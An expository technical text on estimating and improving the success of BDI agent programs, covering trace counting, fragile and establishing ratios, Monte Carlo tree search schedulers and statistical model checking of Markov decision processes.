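The tree with two layers contains only 14 actions. Winikoff and Cranefield had expected agent programs to have many traces, but the effect of retrying surprised them. They were interested in testing, where a common standard is that a thorough set of tests exercises every path through the program, but no set of tests can do that for a BDI agent of any size.

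Most of these traces are very unlikely, so the satisfaction proportion is a poor guide to the satisfaction probability here. If each action in the two-layer tree fails 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, the agent achieves its goal in about 97.8 percent of executions. Yet only 1,024 of the 2,946 traces, or 35 percent, are successful. All but 98 of the failed traces contain at least three failed actions.

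### Fragile and establishing ratios

Yao and colleagues studied another way plans can fail, in which an action for one goal undoes a condition that another goal depends on. This can happen because a BDI agent usually has several intentions at once and switches between them, one action at a time. Suppose the coffee robot also has to deliver mail, and its only plan for this is to clear the tray, pick up the mail, move to the office and deliver the mail. If it clears the tray between picking up the coffee and delivering it, Sam gets no coffee.

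To estimate how likely such conflicts are, Yao and colleagues defined two ratios. A condition is fragile from the step that makes it true until the last step that needs it, counting both of those steps. (If it is true from the start, it is fragile from the start.) The fragile ratio of a condition c for a goal g is the share of all steps, over all coherent traces, on which the condition is fragile:

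fr(c, g) = Σ F(c, t) / Σ L(t)

The establishing ratio is the share of steps that make the condition true:

er(c, g) = Σ E(c, t) / Σ L(t)

Here L(t) is the number of steps in trace t, F(c, t) is the total length of the intervals in which c is fragile, and E(c, t) is the number of steps that make c true. The sums cover every coherent trace of every plan for the goal. The ratios for a single plan use only that plan's traces.

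For the condition "the robot has coffee", the small tree gives:

| Trace | Steps | Fragile steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up, move clockwise, deliver | 3 | 3 |
| Pick up, move counterclockwise three times, deliver | 5 | 5 |
| Order a delivery | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 8 |

The fragile ratio is 8/9 for the goal, 1 for the fetch plan alone, and 0 for the courier plan. One of the mail plan's four steps makes "the robot has no coffee" true, so the plan's establishing ratio for that condition is 1/4. Two goals may interfere when one tree has a high fragile ratio for a condition and the other has a high establishing ratio for the opposite condition.

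Neither ratio is a success rate, because no action fails in this model and every coherent trace therefore achieves its goal if the agent does nothing else. The ratios are relevant to success only when the agent combines several trees, and then the length of the traces matters too. The three-step coffee trace and the four-step mail trace can interleave in 35 ways, and in 14 of them the robot clears its tray while carrying the coffee. With the five-step coffee trace, this happens in 69 of 126 ways. Both coffee traces have a fragile ratio of 1, but the longer one gives the mail plan more opportunities to interfere. The scheduler of Yao and colleagues, which chooses the agent's next action, therefore multiplies the ratios by the average trace length when it estimates the chance of a conflict.

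### The proof that exact ratios are hard to compute

Computing the ratios exactly can take too long, because the number of traces can grow exponentially with the size of the tree. Memory is not a problem, because a computer can generate the traces one at a time and keep running totals of the fragile steps and of all steps.

Yao and colleagues show that computing fragile ratios is #P-hard, and argue that a shortcut is therefore unlikely to exist. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the problems of counting the solutions to a problem in NP, such as counting the assignments of true and false that make a logical formula true. A fast method for computing fragile ratios would give a fast way to solve every problem in #P, and therefore every problem in NP, as would a fast exact method for evaluating plans.

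Their proof builds on earlier work by Shaw, Farwer and Bordini (2008), in *Theoretical and Experimental Results on the Goal-Plan Tree Problem*, who turned logical formulas into goal-plan trees. One of their examples is the formula

(a or b or c) and (not-a or not-b or c)

Each bracket is a clause, and the formula is true if at least one item in each clause is true. Yao and colleagues build a plan with one subgoal for each clause. Each subgoal has three plans, each of which makes one item of the clause true. A trace that makes *a* true for one clause and not-*a* true for another is incoherent, so the coherent traces are consistent ways of making the formula true. The plan containing these subgoals ends with an action that needs an extra condition *p*, which no other action affects, so *p* is fragile throughout. The goal also has an alternative plan, whose traces make the formula false and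 never use *p*. All traces have the same length.

In the example above, the plan has seven coherent traces and the alternative plan has two, so the fragile ratio of p is 7/9. The proof would give 6/8. According to the proof, the goal has one trace for each assignment of true and false to the variables, or 2ⁿ traces for n variables, and the fragile ratio is the share of assignments that make the formula true. Six of the eight assignments do so here, but traces and assignments don't match one to one. A trace that uses c to satisfy both clauses leaves a and b open, so it fits four assignments, some of which also fit other traces.

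The theorem is still true, because a slightly different tree works. The plan begins with an action that makes p true. It then has a subgoal for each variable, with one plan that makes the variable true and one that makes it false. Next, it has a subgoal for each clause, with seven plans, one for each combination of values that makes the clause true. Each of these plans is a single action that requires exactly that combination. The last action requires p. Once the agent has set the variables, each true clause has exactly one usable plan and a false clause has none. The plan therefore has exactly one coherent trace for every assignment that makes the formula true.

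The alternative plan sets the variables in the same way, then takes idle steps until its traces are equally long, and never uses p. It has 2ⁿ traces. If k assignments make the formula true, the fragile ratio of p is k/(k + 2ⁿ), so anyone who knows the ratio can work out k. In the example, the ratio is 6/14, so k = 6. A similar argument works for the establishing ratio.

### Ten thousand simulations per plan

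Yao and colleagues therefore estimate the ratios by simulation. For every plan in a tree, including the plans for subgoals, they generate 10,000 random traces. They count the fragile steps, the establishing steps and all steps in the sample, and calculate the ratios from these totals. For a goal, they pool the samples of its plans. A developer has to do this only once, before the agent starts work.

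At that stage nobody knows what situation the agent will face, so Yao and colleagues assume that every consistent environment is possible. Whenever a simulated step requires a condition that no earlier step has affected, the simulation treats the condition as true. For example, the coffee robot can order a delivery because the simulation treats a courier as available. Each coherent trace could happen in some environment, and the simulation requires no other model of the world.

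Under this assumption, the ratios describe the agent's program alone, so they don't become outdated when the world changes. But the assumption ignores how likely each environment is. If the coffee shop never has a free courier, the robot always fetches the coffee itself, and "the robot has coffee" is fragile at every step. If a courier is always free and the robot prefers to order, the condition is never fragile. The fragile ratio is 0.89 in both cases, because a trace that depends on an extraordinary coincidence counts as much as one the agent will follow every day.

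The aircraft example also depended on assumptions about the environment, but those assumptions were explicit, so a reader who doubted that a hit takes at least 120 time units could change the number and repeat the test. Here there is no such number, so someone who knew how often couriers were free would have to add that to the simulation and decide how the robot chooses between its plans. The result would be a probability-weighted estimate, which is a different quantity from the ratio that Yao and colleagues defined.

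### Random choices do not give a uniform sample

The ratios count each trace once, so a simulation that estimates them has to give every coherent trace the same chance of appearing. Picking among the available plans with equal probability whenever the agent reaches a goal does this only if the plans have equal numbers of traces.

Suppose a goal has two plans. One has a single trace, which succeeds. The other has nine traces, of which three succeed. Four of the ten traces succeed, so the satisfaction proportion is 0.40. A simulation that picks between the plans at random, and then picks uniformly among the traces of the chosen plan, succeeds with probability 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3, which is about 0.67. As the number of runs grows, the estimate approaches 0.67 rather than 0.40.

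The estimator for goals has the same fault, because it pools 10,000 traces from every plan regardless of how many different traces the plan has. In the coffee tree, simulating the fetch plan produces about 40,000 steps, all fragile, if both usable routes are equally common. The courier plan adds 10,000 steps, none fragile. The estimate is therefore about 0.80, but the exact ratio is 0.89. Within a plan, the estimate depends on how the simulation chooses among the plans for each subgoal. Yao and colleagues call their simulations pseudorandom but don't give the probabilities. If every plan for a subgoal is equally likely to be chosen, the problem recurs at every level of the tree.

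This problem is familiar in software testing. In *Uniform Random Sampling of Traces in Very Large Models*, Denise, Gaudel and colleagues (2006) studied random walks, which test a system by moving repeatedly to a randomly chosen next state. If some states lead to many more traces than others, a walk that treats all next states alike visits the parts of the system with many traces too rarely. They therefore weight each option by the number of traces that continue from it. In the example with ten traces, the simulation would pick the plan with nine traces 90 percent of the time and the other plan 10 percent, for an expected result of 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.40.

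Calculating the weights requires counting traces, which can take a lot of computation in a large system. For systems made of several modules that run side by side, *Uniform Random Sampling of Traces in Very Large Models* counts the traces of each module separately and then calculates how many ways they can interleave, which avoids building a model of the entire system. A related technique chooses the weights so that tests reach particular features of a program. This requires solving large systems of linear equations, and *An Approximation-based Approach for the Random Exploration of Large Models* (2018) proposes approximating the solutions by sampling.

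If every trace of a goal-plan tree were coherent, the traces would be easy to count. Adding the counts for each goal's plans and multiplying the counts for each plan's subgoals gives the number of traces below every point in the tree in a single pass, even when the numbers are as large as 9 × 10¹⁸. A simulation could then start at the top and pick each plan in proportion to its count.

This doesn't work when traces must be coherent, because a choice made for one subgoal can rule out choices for a later one, so the number of coherent traces is no longer a product of separate counts. Deciding whether a tree has any coherent trace is NP-complete, which Shaw and colleagues proved for a version that also includes limited resources such as energy. In the worst cases, simulation therefore loses the advantage it had with the sand-castle plans, where every run took little computation.

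One remedy is to sample uniformly from all traces and discard the incoherent ones, which leaves a uniform sample of the coherent ones. This works well if a reasonable share of traces is coherent. But a plan with 20 subgoals and three one-step plans for each has about 3.5 billion traces, and if only one is coherent, the simulation needs that many attempts on average to find it.

A simulation could instead choose at each subgoal only among plans that fit the steps so far. This avoids many dead ends but makes the sample uneven again. In the tree that Yao and colleagues would build for the formula above, a simulation that starts with a or b has two ways to continue, and one that starts with c has three. Each trace that starts with a or b then has a probability of 1/6, and each that starts with c has a probability of 1/9. In a uniform sample, each of the seven traces would have a probability of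 1/7.

How much this matters depends on the shape of the tree. In a full tree with no incoherent traces, all the plans for a goal have the same number of traces, so random choices give a uniform sample. Yao and colleagues avoided full trees in their experiments because they suspected their estimates would be more accurate on such trees, and they wanted a fair comparison with other methods. Each of their plans had a 20 percent chance of having no subgoals, even near the top of the tree. In a tree with six layers of goals, a plan without subgoals has one trace, while another plan for the same goal can have more than 10¹⁸.

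They also gave the short traces extra preconditions so that agents wouldn't find them too easy. This exposed short traces to more conflicts than long ones, and random choices produce short traces far more often than the definition calls for. The estimated fragile ratios are therefore probably too high, though by less than one would expect from the trace counts, because each short trace adds few steps to the totals.

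The uneven sample may still describe the agent's behaviour better than the exact ratio would, because it gives short traces more weight. Yao and colleagues mention that agents tend to favour short paths through unbalanced trees. A uniform sample would almost never include these paths, since nearly all the possible traces are long. It would then be better to state which choices the agent is likely to make and define the ratio to match, because the current definition and the simulation weight the traces differently.

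### How accurate are the estimates?

Yao and colleagues report how many goals a scheduler achieves when it uses their estimates, and how much computation it saves, but they don't compare the estimates with exact values. This is a sensible test of the scheduler, but only indirect evidence about the estimates. A scheduler can make good choices with ratios that are all somewhat too high, as long as it can still identify which combinations of goals are risky.

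Small trees would allow a direct check of the estimator. A tree with four layers of goals has at most 32,768 traces, so a program can list them all, discard the incoherent ones and compute each ratio exactly. It can then run the estimator several hundred times on the same tree. The spread of the estimates shows the sampling error, and the difference between their average and the exact ratio shows the bias, which comes from how the simulation picks plans.

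For many plans, listing all the traces would take less computation than simulating them. In a four-layer tree with two plans per goal and two subgoals per plan, any plan below the top level has at most 64 traces. Ten thousand simulations would run each trace more than 150 times on average and still give only an estimate.

With six layers of goals, 10,000 simulations cover at most about one trace in 900 trillion. But when the sample is uniform, the accuracy of an estimate depends little on coverage. For a yes-or-no question about the traces, Hoeffding's inequality implies that an estimate from 10,000 independent samples is within 0.014 of the true proportion with 95 percent confidence, whatever the size of the tree.

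In 2010, Singh and colleagues used coverage as a measure of confidence for BDI agents that learn from experience which plans work. The more of a plan's possible executions an agent had tried, the higher its confidence in what it had learned about the plan. This makes sense for an agent that is still learning. A plan may have failed only because the agent picked bad plans for its subgoals, and an agent that repeats a few familiar choices isn't sampling at random. But in a large tree, the share of executions tried stays close to zero however long the agent runs, even when it has plenty of evidence about the plan.

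Coverage also never goes down, so an agent that had tried everything would remain confident after the world changed. In 2011, Singh, Sardina and colleagues introduced another confidence measure in *Integrating Learning into a BDI Agent for Environments with Changing Dynamics*. It was designed to handle larger plan libraries and to let the agent learn again whenever conditions change. They demonstrated it on an energy management controller.

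### Exact answers for small agent programs

For small programs, researchers can avoid sampling. *Quantitative Verification and Strategy Synthesis for BDI Agents* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2023) translates BDI programs into Markov decision processes, which are Markov chains with choices added. The probabilities describe the outcomes of actions, and the choices are the agent's decisions about which goal to work on and which plan to use. PRISM and Storm then calculate the lowest and highest probability of success over all possible ways of making those decisions.

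Suppose, for example, that a robot has to wrap two products and move them to storage before they decay. If it uses expensive wrapping, wrapping and moving each fail 10 percent of the time; with cheap wrapping, each fails 30 percent of the time. The highest probability of handling both products successfully is 0.6561, or 0.9^4, because all four actions must succeed. To achieve this, the robot has to wrap the more urgent product first, then the other, before moving either. If it must use cheap wrapping for one product, the highest probability falls to 0.3969. The lowest probability is 0, because a robot that divides its time badly misses the deadlines.

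In another example, a rover has to visit two sites and perform an experiment at each. Its movements always succeed, yet its probability of completing the mission ranges from 0 to 1. In the bad case, it drives to one site, then switches to its other goal and drives away before doing the experiment. The programming language discards plans that have failed, so if this happens enough times, the rover has no plan left for reaching the sites.

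These ranges show how much a success rate can depend on the agent's choices. A simulation that made the robot's decisions at random would give a single figure between 0 and 0.6561. That figure would apply only to a robot that also decided at random. The exact method gives the whole range and can produce the strategy that achieves the best result. However, it needs a probability for every uncertain outcome. Yao and colleagues avoided this requirement by assuming that every consistent environment was possible.

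It also has the usual difficulty with large problems. Archibald, Sevegnani and Xu (2025) tested a later version on a drone that checks patches of wetland for flooding. As they added patches, the time to build the model on a laptop grew exponentially, from a couple of seconds to a couple of hours. Calculating the probability from a finished model took less than a hundredth of a second.

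## Simulating ahead to choose an agent's next step

Yao and colleagues designed the fragile and establishing ratios for an agent that has several goals and must keep deciding which one to work on. Researchers call this the intention progression problem. Logan (2023) sums it up as "what should I do next?" in *Intention Progression Competition 2024*, a call for entries to a contest on the subject. The agent has to choose a plan for each goal and decide how to interleave the plans' steps, because one plan can undo what another needs.

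### A rover with two goals

*Action-Level Intention Selection for BDI Agents* (Yao and Logan, 2016) gives the example of a Mars rover that has to analyse a rock and send an image. For the rock, it collects a sample, which it can do only in the right location, and then analyses it, which overwrites its data buffer. For the image, it compresses the picture stored in the same buffer and then transmits it, which takes the rover out of position.

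If each plan keeps its own steps in order, the four steps can interleave in six ways, and four of these achieve both goals. The other two, which finish one plan before starting the other, fail because either the image is gone or the rover has moved.

Larger problems have too many possible orders to list. Ten plans of 15 steps each can interleave in about 4 × 10¹⁴¹ ways. Many agent languages therefore use a simple rule. "First in, first out" completes the plan for one goal before starting the next, which fails for the rover. "Round robin" takes one step from each plan in turn, which works for the rover but generally gives plans many chances to interfere with one another. Yao and Logan tested both rules on a program that controls a lift. With round robin, the program achieved an average of only 1.1 of 10 goals, because one plan could bring the lift to a passenger's floor and another could send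 it away before the passenger boarded.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Yao and Logan's scheduler, SA, tries out possible orders in simulation before the agent acts. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. The search builds its own tree, separate from the goal-plan trees. Each node represents the steps taken so far and the resulting state of the world, and each branch is a possible next step. One round of the search has four phases:

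1. Selection: the program starts at the agent's current state and follows the most promising branches until it reaches a node that has no branches yet.
2. Expansion: it adds a branch for every step the agent could take from there, and picks one of the new nodes at random.
3. Simulation: it simulates several runs from the new node, choosing each step at random, until the agent has achieved every goal or no step is possible. The highest number of goals achieved in any of these runs becomes the node's value. If runs tie, the program prefers the one whose goals took more similar amounts of time.
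4. Back-propagation: it adds the value to the records of every node on the path back to the start.

To decide which branch is most promising, the standard method gives each one a score:

score = x + k√(ln N / n)

Here x is the average value found through the branch, n is the number of rounds that have used it, and N is the number of rounds that have reached the node above. The constant k determines how strongly the search favours less-used branches. *Planning Task Shielding* (2026) gives √2 as a typical choice when values lie between 0 and 1. Suppose 100 rounds have reached a node, of which 60 used a branch with an average of 0.9 and 5 used a branch with an average of 0.7. With k = √2, the scores are 1.29 and 2.06, so the search chooses the less-used branch. SA uses a variant that Schadd, Winands and colleagues developed for the puzzle SameGame (*Single-Player Monte-Carlo Tree Search*). It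 adds a term that is larger when a branch's results vary widely.

In the rover example, suppose the search first looks at collecting the sample. In half of the random runs, the rover analyses the sample immediately and loses the image, and in the other half it achieves both goals. Ten runs will almost certainly include one that achieves both, so the node gets a value of 2. In later rounds, the search looks one step further. Every run in which the rover analyses the sample next achieves one goal, while every run in which it compresses the image next achieves two.

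*A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Dam, D'Eramo and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof that search with the standard formula converges to the best choice as the number of rounds grows without limit. SA stops after 100 rounds of ten runs each, so how well it works has to be tested by experiment.

Yao and Logan tested SA on 50 sets of ten synthetic goal-plan trees. In a static environment, where only the agent's actions change anything, SA achieved all ten goals in every setting. In the hardest setting, about three-quarters of the goals had only one plan, and every plan contained five actions. There, first in, first out achieved 6.5 goals and round robin achieved 1.3. A method that postpones a goal when pursuing it would destroy a condition in use achieved 8.3. SA took 35 milliseconds to work out a complete order for about 150 actions.

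SA did worse when the environment changed on its own, because its simulated runs include no such changes. With about two random changes per step, SA achieved between 8.7 and 9.1 goals, depending on the setting. The best of the other methods achieved between 8.2 and 8.6.

### Simulating only in doubtful cases

Many random runs waste computing time because they combine steps in obviously bad ways. Yao and colleagues therefore built a second scheduler, SQ, which first uses the precomputed ratios to estimate whether the agent's plans will conflict.

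With ten goals, SQ first estimates the probability that all ten plans can proceed without a conflict. If the estimate is 0.5 or more, SQ gives the node a value of ten without simulating anything. If it is 0.1 or less, SQ moves on to the group of nine goals with the highest estimate. SQ simulates runs only when an estimate falls between 0.1 and 0.5, and then takes the best result, as SA does.

The estimate starts from pairs of plans. Suppose that one plan needs a condition to stay true for f steps, and that e of the n steps in another plan would destroy it. The estimated probability of a conflict is

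c = 1 − C(n − e, f) / C(n, f)

where C(n, f) is the number of ways to choose f items from n. The formula treats the other plan as a bag of steps and draws f of them at random, one for each step during which the condition has to survive. There is a conflict unless all the drawn steps are harmless. If 2 of the other plan's 10 steps are destructive and the condition has to last for 3 steps, there are 120 possible draws, of which 56 are harmless. The probability of a conflict is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53.

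SQ calculates 1 − c, the probability of no conflict, for every condition and every pair of plans, in both directions, and multiplies the results.

### How rough the estimate is

The formula overestimates the chance of conflict between the coffee robot's plans. For the three-step coffee trace and the four-step mail plan, it gives a probability of 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, but only 14 of the 35 possible interleavings, or 40 percent, produce a conflict. The estimate is too high mainly because the formula assumes that the robot already has the coffee when the plan begins, whereas the robot can safely clear its tray before picking up the coffee. SQ also treats all the fragile steps as one unbroken stretch. Yao and colleagues describe these assumptions as the worst case. Once the robot has chosen the fetch plan, SQ no longer counts the pickup as a fragile step, which reduces the estimate to 0.50.

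Applying the formula to the five-step coffee trace means drawing five steps from a four-step plan, which results in zero divided by zero. Yao and colleagues don't explain how SQ handles such cases.

SQ also uses averages for goals whose plans it has not yet chosen. Suppose a goal has two equally common plans of ten steps, one with four destructive steps and one with none. The average is two, which gives the same 0.53 as before if the condition must last three steps. Applying the formula to each plan separately gives 0.83 and 0, for an average of 0.42, and the risk is 0 if the agent deliberately picks the harmless plan.

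Multiplying the probabilities assumes that conflicts are independent, but a single step can destroy several conditions at once. If two conditions are always fragile together and the same steps destroy both, the chance that both survive is 0.47 in the example above, but SQ multiplies 0.47 by itself and gets 0.22. Small errors also compound, because ten goals give 90 ordered pairs of plans. If each pair has a 1 percent risk of conflict, the product is about 0.40, and SQ simulates. If the estimated risk is 3 percent, the product is about 0.06, and SQ rules out achieving all ten goals without simulating.

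In each of these examples, SQ overestimates the danger. This doesn't necessarily lead to bad decisions, because the agent only has to know which next step is best. If SQ overestimates the danger equally for every step, the ranking stays the same.

### More goals from fewer runs

Yao and colleagues compared SQ with a plain tree search much like SA, again on 50 sets of ten synthetic trees, with a maximum depth of four to six layers of goals. Both methods used 100 rounds per decision. The table shows the average number of goals achieved and the time needed to work out a complete order, in milliseconds:

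| Depth | Runs per node | Goals, plain search | Goals, SQ | Time, plain search | Time, SQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 1,406 | 900 |
| 4 | 10 | 9.7 | 9.8 | 290 | 230 |
| 4 | 1 | 9.0 | 9.2 | 45 | 185 |
| 5 | 100 | 8.9 | 9.6 | 1,603 | 1,002 |
| 5 | 10 | 8.7 | 9.1 | 352 | 276 |
| 5 | 1 | 7.7 | 8.9 | 56 | 213 |
| 6 | 100 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 1,737 | 1,121 |
| 6 | 10 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 415 | 318 |
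| 6 | 1 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 66 | 231 |

At depth 6 with 100 runs per node, SQ achieved 8.0 goals, compared with 7.5 for plain search, and used 36 percent as many simulated runs. With one run per node, SQ still achieved more goals than plain search but took more than three times as long, because calculating the estimates took longer than the simulations it avoided would have taken.

At depth 6, SQ with ten runs per node achieved slightly more goals than plain search with 100, in less than a fifth of the time. At depth 5, SQ needed only one run per node to match plain search with 100. Yao and colleagues give no margins of error, so a gap such as 9.8 against 9.7 could be chance, but SQ did at least as well as plain search in all nine settings.

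The times leave out the simulations that produced the ratios. With these settings, a tree with six layers has about 975 plans on average, so 10,000 runs per plan comes to almost 10 million runs for one tree. These runs are done only once, and most are only a few steps long. But plain search at depth 6 needed only 4 million runs to schedule a set of ten trees, so SQ's preparation is worthwhile only if the agent uses the same program many times.

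The environment in these experiments was static. SQ recalculates its estimates from the current situation before each step, so Yao and colleagues expect it to handle outside changes, but they didn't test this.

### The best of several runs

SA and SQ record the best of a node's simulated runs, which can be much better than a typical one. If a random run achieves every goal with probability q, the best of b runs does so with probability 1 − (1 − q)^b. A node from which only 1 in 20 random runs achieves every goal therefore has a 40 percent chance of looking perfect after 10 runs and a 99.4 percent chance after 100.

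The best simulated result may be the right measure for an agent that controls the order of its own steps, such as the rover, which doesn't have to act at random. If each action's effect is certain and nothing else changes, an order that worked once in simulation will work again, provided the model is accurate. The agent could then do at least as well as its best simulated result.

The agent must remember the successful order, since a new search before the next step may not find it again. Schadd and colleagues point out that a puzzle has no opponent, so a program can search once and then play the whole sequence of moves. Yao and Logan suggest that an agent keep following a successful order until its goals or the environment change. During the search, however, the average score may be a better guide than the best one. Schadd and colleagues stored the best score but got their best results when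 they back-propagated the plain average.

When outcomes depend on chance, the best run can be misleading. The coffee plan from the first section succeeds 81 percent of the time, but the best of ten runs will almost certainly be a success, even though the robot can't choose whether it spills the coffee. *Generalized Mean Estimation in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2019) reports that using the maximum leads to overestimates, especially when outcomes are random. A similar bias, known as the winner's curse, affects experiments that compare several treatments. *Valuing Winners* (2026) explains that the estimate for whichever treatment looks best tends to be too high.

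Averages have the opposite fault, because they include the results of bad choices that the agent would avoid. Dam and colleagues propose a compromise, the power mean, which raises the values to a power p, averages them, and takes the p-th root. If the search has tried two options equally often and they achieved one and two goals on average, the ordinary average is 1.5. With p = 10, the power mean is 1.87, and it approaches 2 as p increases.

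Neither SA nor SQ estimates how often the agent will succeed. Estimating that requires running the whole agent, including its scheduler, many times and counting the goals it achieves. In the experiments, SQ at depth 6 achieved 8.0 goals out of ten by this measure, which is lower than a typical best-of-100 value would be.

### Uncertain beliefs

An agent doesn't always know whether a plan's conditions hold. Yao, Alechina and colleagues (2020), in *Intention Progression under Uncertainty*, give the example of an automated taxi that is 75 percent sure that passengers are waiting at a taxi rank. Their scheduler, SAU, gives each node two states, one in which the step works and one in which it fails because a condition was false. It simulates runs from both and weights the results by how likely the agent thinks each state is. If the agent is 75 percent sure of success, and an average of eight goals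 are achieved after success and six after failure, the weighted value is 7.5.

SAU averages the results of its runs instead of taking the best one, which makes sense because the taxi can't control whether passengers are waiting. After the search, SAU chooses the step it tried most often.

In a static environment, SAU and SA both achieved 9.58 of ten goals with perfect information. The study then introduced errors into SAU's beliefs. If a condition is true and the agent is 60 percent sure of it, the error is 0.4. SAU achieved 9.30 goals with the mean error set to zero, which still left some random error, and 6.46 with a mean error of 0.7, when most of its beliefs were more wrong than right. First in, first out achieved only 6.16 even with perfect information. SAU may have kept achieving goals despite the errors partly because it could learn from a failed action and try another plan.

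In a changing environment, SAU achieved 7.98 goals with perfect information and 5.10 with a mean error of 0.7. Its search doesn't account for future changes in the environment, and the accuracy of its weights depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are.

### Goals about the whole trace

Some goals, such as reaching a location without climbing a slope steeper than 5 percent, concern how an agent gets somewhere as well as where it ends up. The scheduler in *Intention Progression with Temporally Extended Goals* (2024) therefore checks each goal against the whole trace of a simulated run.

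The method tracks a goal during execution with a reward machine, a small set of states with rules for moving between them. For the goal "reach this cell without falling into a hole", the machine starts in a waiting state. It moves to a success state with a reward if the rover arrives, or to a failure state with a penalty if the rover falls into a hole first. The scheduler adds up the rewards and penalties for all goals in each run, and again uses the best total from ten runs as the node's value.

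The test used a simulated rover on a 21-by-21 grid with ten holes. The rover had to carry out experiments at random locations and return to base. Its battery lasted 50 actions, with one planned recharge. It completed every experiment when there were 8 to 11, and an average of 14.5 when there were 15. Some of the harder maps may have had no complete solution. The test did not compare the rover with another scheduler or calculate the best possible result, so it is unclear how much better the rover could have done.

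Falling into a hole or running out of battery carried a penalty of minus infinity, so a single violation would have made the average for that setting minus infinity. The averages were finite, so none of the 400 runs can have contained a violation, which puts the average violation rate on such maps below about 0.75 percent at 95 percent confidence. But every move in this simulator always had its intended effect. On slippery ground, nine out of ten runs from a node could end in a hole, and the node would still get a perfect value from the best run.

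## Environments whose choices have no known probabilities

The simulators described so far either assign each outside event a probability or omit such events. Often a modeller knows what could happen but not how likely it is. Two programs may act in either order, a network may deliver or drop a message, and an attacker may target any of several machines. A model can list these options without probabilities, but a simulator needs some way to choose among them to complete a run.

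When the probabilities of an environment's choices are unknown, many tools pick among the choices at random. Budde, D'Argenio and colleagues (2020) mention PRISM and UPPAAL SMC as examples in *An efficient statistical model checker for nondeterminism and rare events*. Suppose a plan succeeds with probability 0.99 if the environment responds one way and 0.50 if it responds another. Picking each response with equal probability gives an estimate of about 0.745. This is far above the worst case of 0.50, and it is the true average only if the environment responds each way half the time.

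Random picking can also miss a failure completely. If a plan fails only after 20 particular yes-or-no choices, random picks produce that sequence about once in a million runs (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). Ten thousand runs have less than a 1 percent chance of including it, but an attacker who knew the sequence could cause the failure every time. *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (D'Argenio, Legay and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a computer virus that must cross a barrier of protected machines to reach its target. Simulating random spread gives little information about a virus programmed to take the best route.

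A scheduler is a rule that settles every choice a model leaves open. The programs in the previous section that chose an agent's next step were schedulers, but a scheduler can also settle the environment's choices. Once every choice is settled, a Markov decision process becomes a Markov chain, and ordinary simulation works. The useful results are the lowest and highest probabilities of achieving the goal over all schedulers. Exact tools can calculate these for small models, as Archibald and colleagues did for the robot that wraps products. For larger models, researchers use simulation to search among the schedulers.

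### Learning a near-worst scheduler

Henriques, Martins and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes*, combined simulation with reinforcement learning, in which a program repeats the choices that led to a desired result. Here the "desired" result is usually a failure. The user sets a limit, such as 0.05, and asks whether the probability of failure stays within it under every scheduler. The algorithm tries to find a scheduler that breaks the limit:

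1. It starts with a scheduler that gives every option in every state the same probability.
2. It simulates a batch of runs, typically 2,000, and checks whether each one ends in failure.
3. It gives each option in each state a score, which is the share of failures among the visits in which the scheduler picked that option.
4. It shifts probability towards the option with the highest score in each state, then mixes the result with the old scheduler.
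5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, typically 30 times in all.
6. It turns the result into a fixed rule that always picks the most probable option in each state.
7. It runs a statistical test of whether the failure probability under this rule is above the limit. If it is, the answer is "false". If not, the search starts again from step 1, and after a set number of attempts the answer is "probably true".

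Suppose a network can deliver or drop a message, and the scores are 0.2 for delivering and 0.6 for dropping. If step 4 reserves 90 percent of the probability for the highest-scoring option and divides the rest in proportion to the scores, dropping gets 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.975. Mixing this equally with the old value of 0.5 gives about 0.74. Delivering keeps a probability of about 0.26, so later rounds can still show that it is the more dangerous choice.

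"False" is the more reliable answer because it comes with a specific scheduler that breaks the limit. The final test checks that scheduler directly, however the algorithm found it, and an engineer can use it to locate the fault. "Probably true" means only that several searches found no such scheduler.

Henriques and colleagues use a formula for the number of attempts needed:

T = log(η) / log(1 − q)

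Here q is the chance that one attempt finds a scheduler that breaks the limit, if one exists, and η is the accepted chance that every attempt misses it. If q is 0.5, ten attempts reduce the chance of a miss to about 1 in 1,000. If q is 0.05, the same confidence requires 135 attempts. But nobody knows q for a new model, so a user cannot use the formula to work out how much to trust a particular "probably true" result.

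The 20-choice failure shows how small q can be. The algorithm has nothing to reinforce until a run fails, and 60,000 random runs (30 batches of 2,000) have only about a 6 percent chance of including a failure.

### Results on networks and robots

In the first test, several processes shared a resource that only one was supposed to use at a time, but a bug sometimes let one process use it while another was doing so. The highest possible probability of a violation was 0.988. With 10 processes and about 10⁴ states, the algorithm found a scheduler with an estimated violation probability of 0.9825 in 98 seconds. With 100 processes and about 10³¹ states, it found one with an estimated probability of 0.9869 in just under two hours.

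Henriques and colleagues then compared the algorithm with PRISM's exact method. CSMA and WLAN are models of network protocols, with a parameter for how long devices wait after a collision. In the robot model, two robots on a grid each have to pick up an object and then meet, but a move can land them some distance from where they intended to go. The table shows the highest limit that the algorithm proved false in each model:

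| Model | Exact maximum | Highest limit proved false | Time, learning | Time, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSMA, 3 devices, parameter 4 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 36 s | 136 s |
| CSMA, 3 devices, parameter 6 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 19 s | 2,995 s |
| CSMA, 4 devices, parameter 4 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 69 s | 16,244 s |
| CSMA, 4 devices, parameter 6 | Unknown | 0.95, in some executions | 259 s | Timed out |
| WLAN, parameter 5 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 11 s | 1.6 s |
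| Robots, 50 × 50 grid, error up to 2 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 250 s | 3,651 s |
| Robots, 200 × 200 grid, error up to 3 | Unknown | 0.90 | 1,129 s | Timed out |

In the robot model, the robots make the choices that have no known probabilities, and the event is success. Disproving that the probability of success is at most 0.90 means finding a plan that works more than 90 percent of the time. The same algorithm can therefore search for a good plan or a harmful environment.

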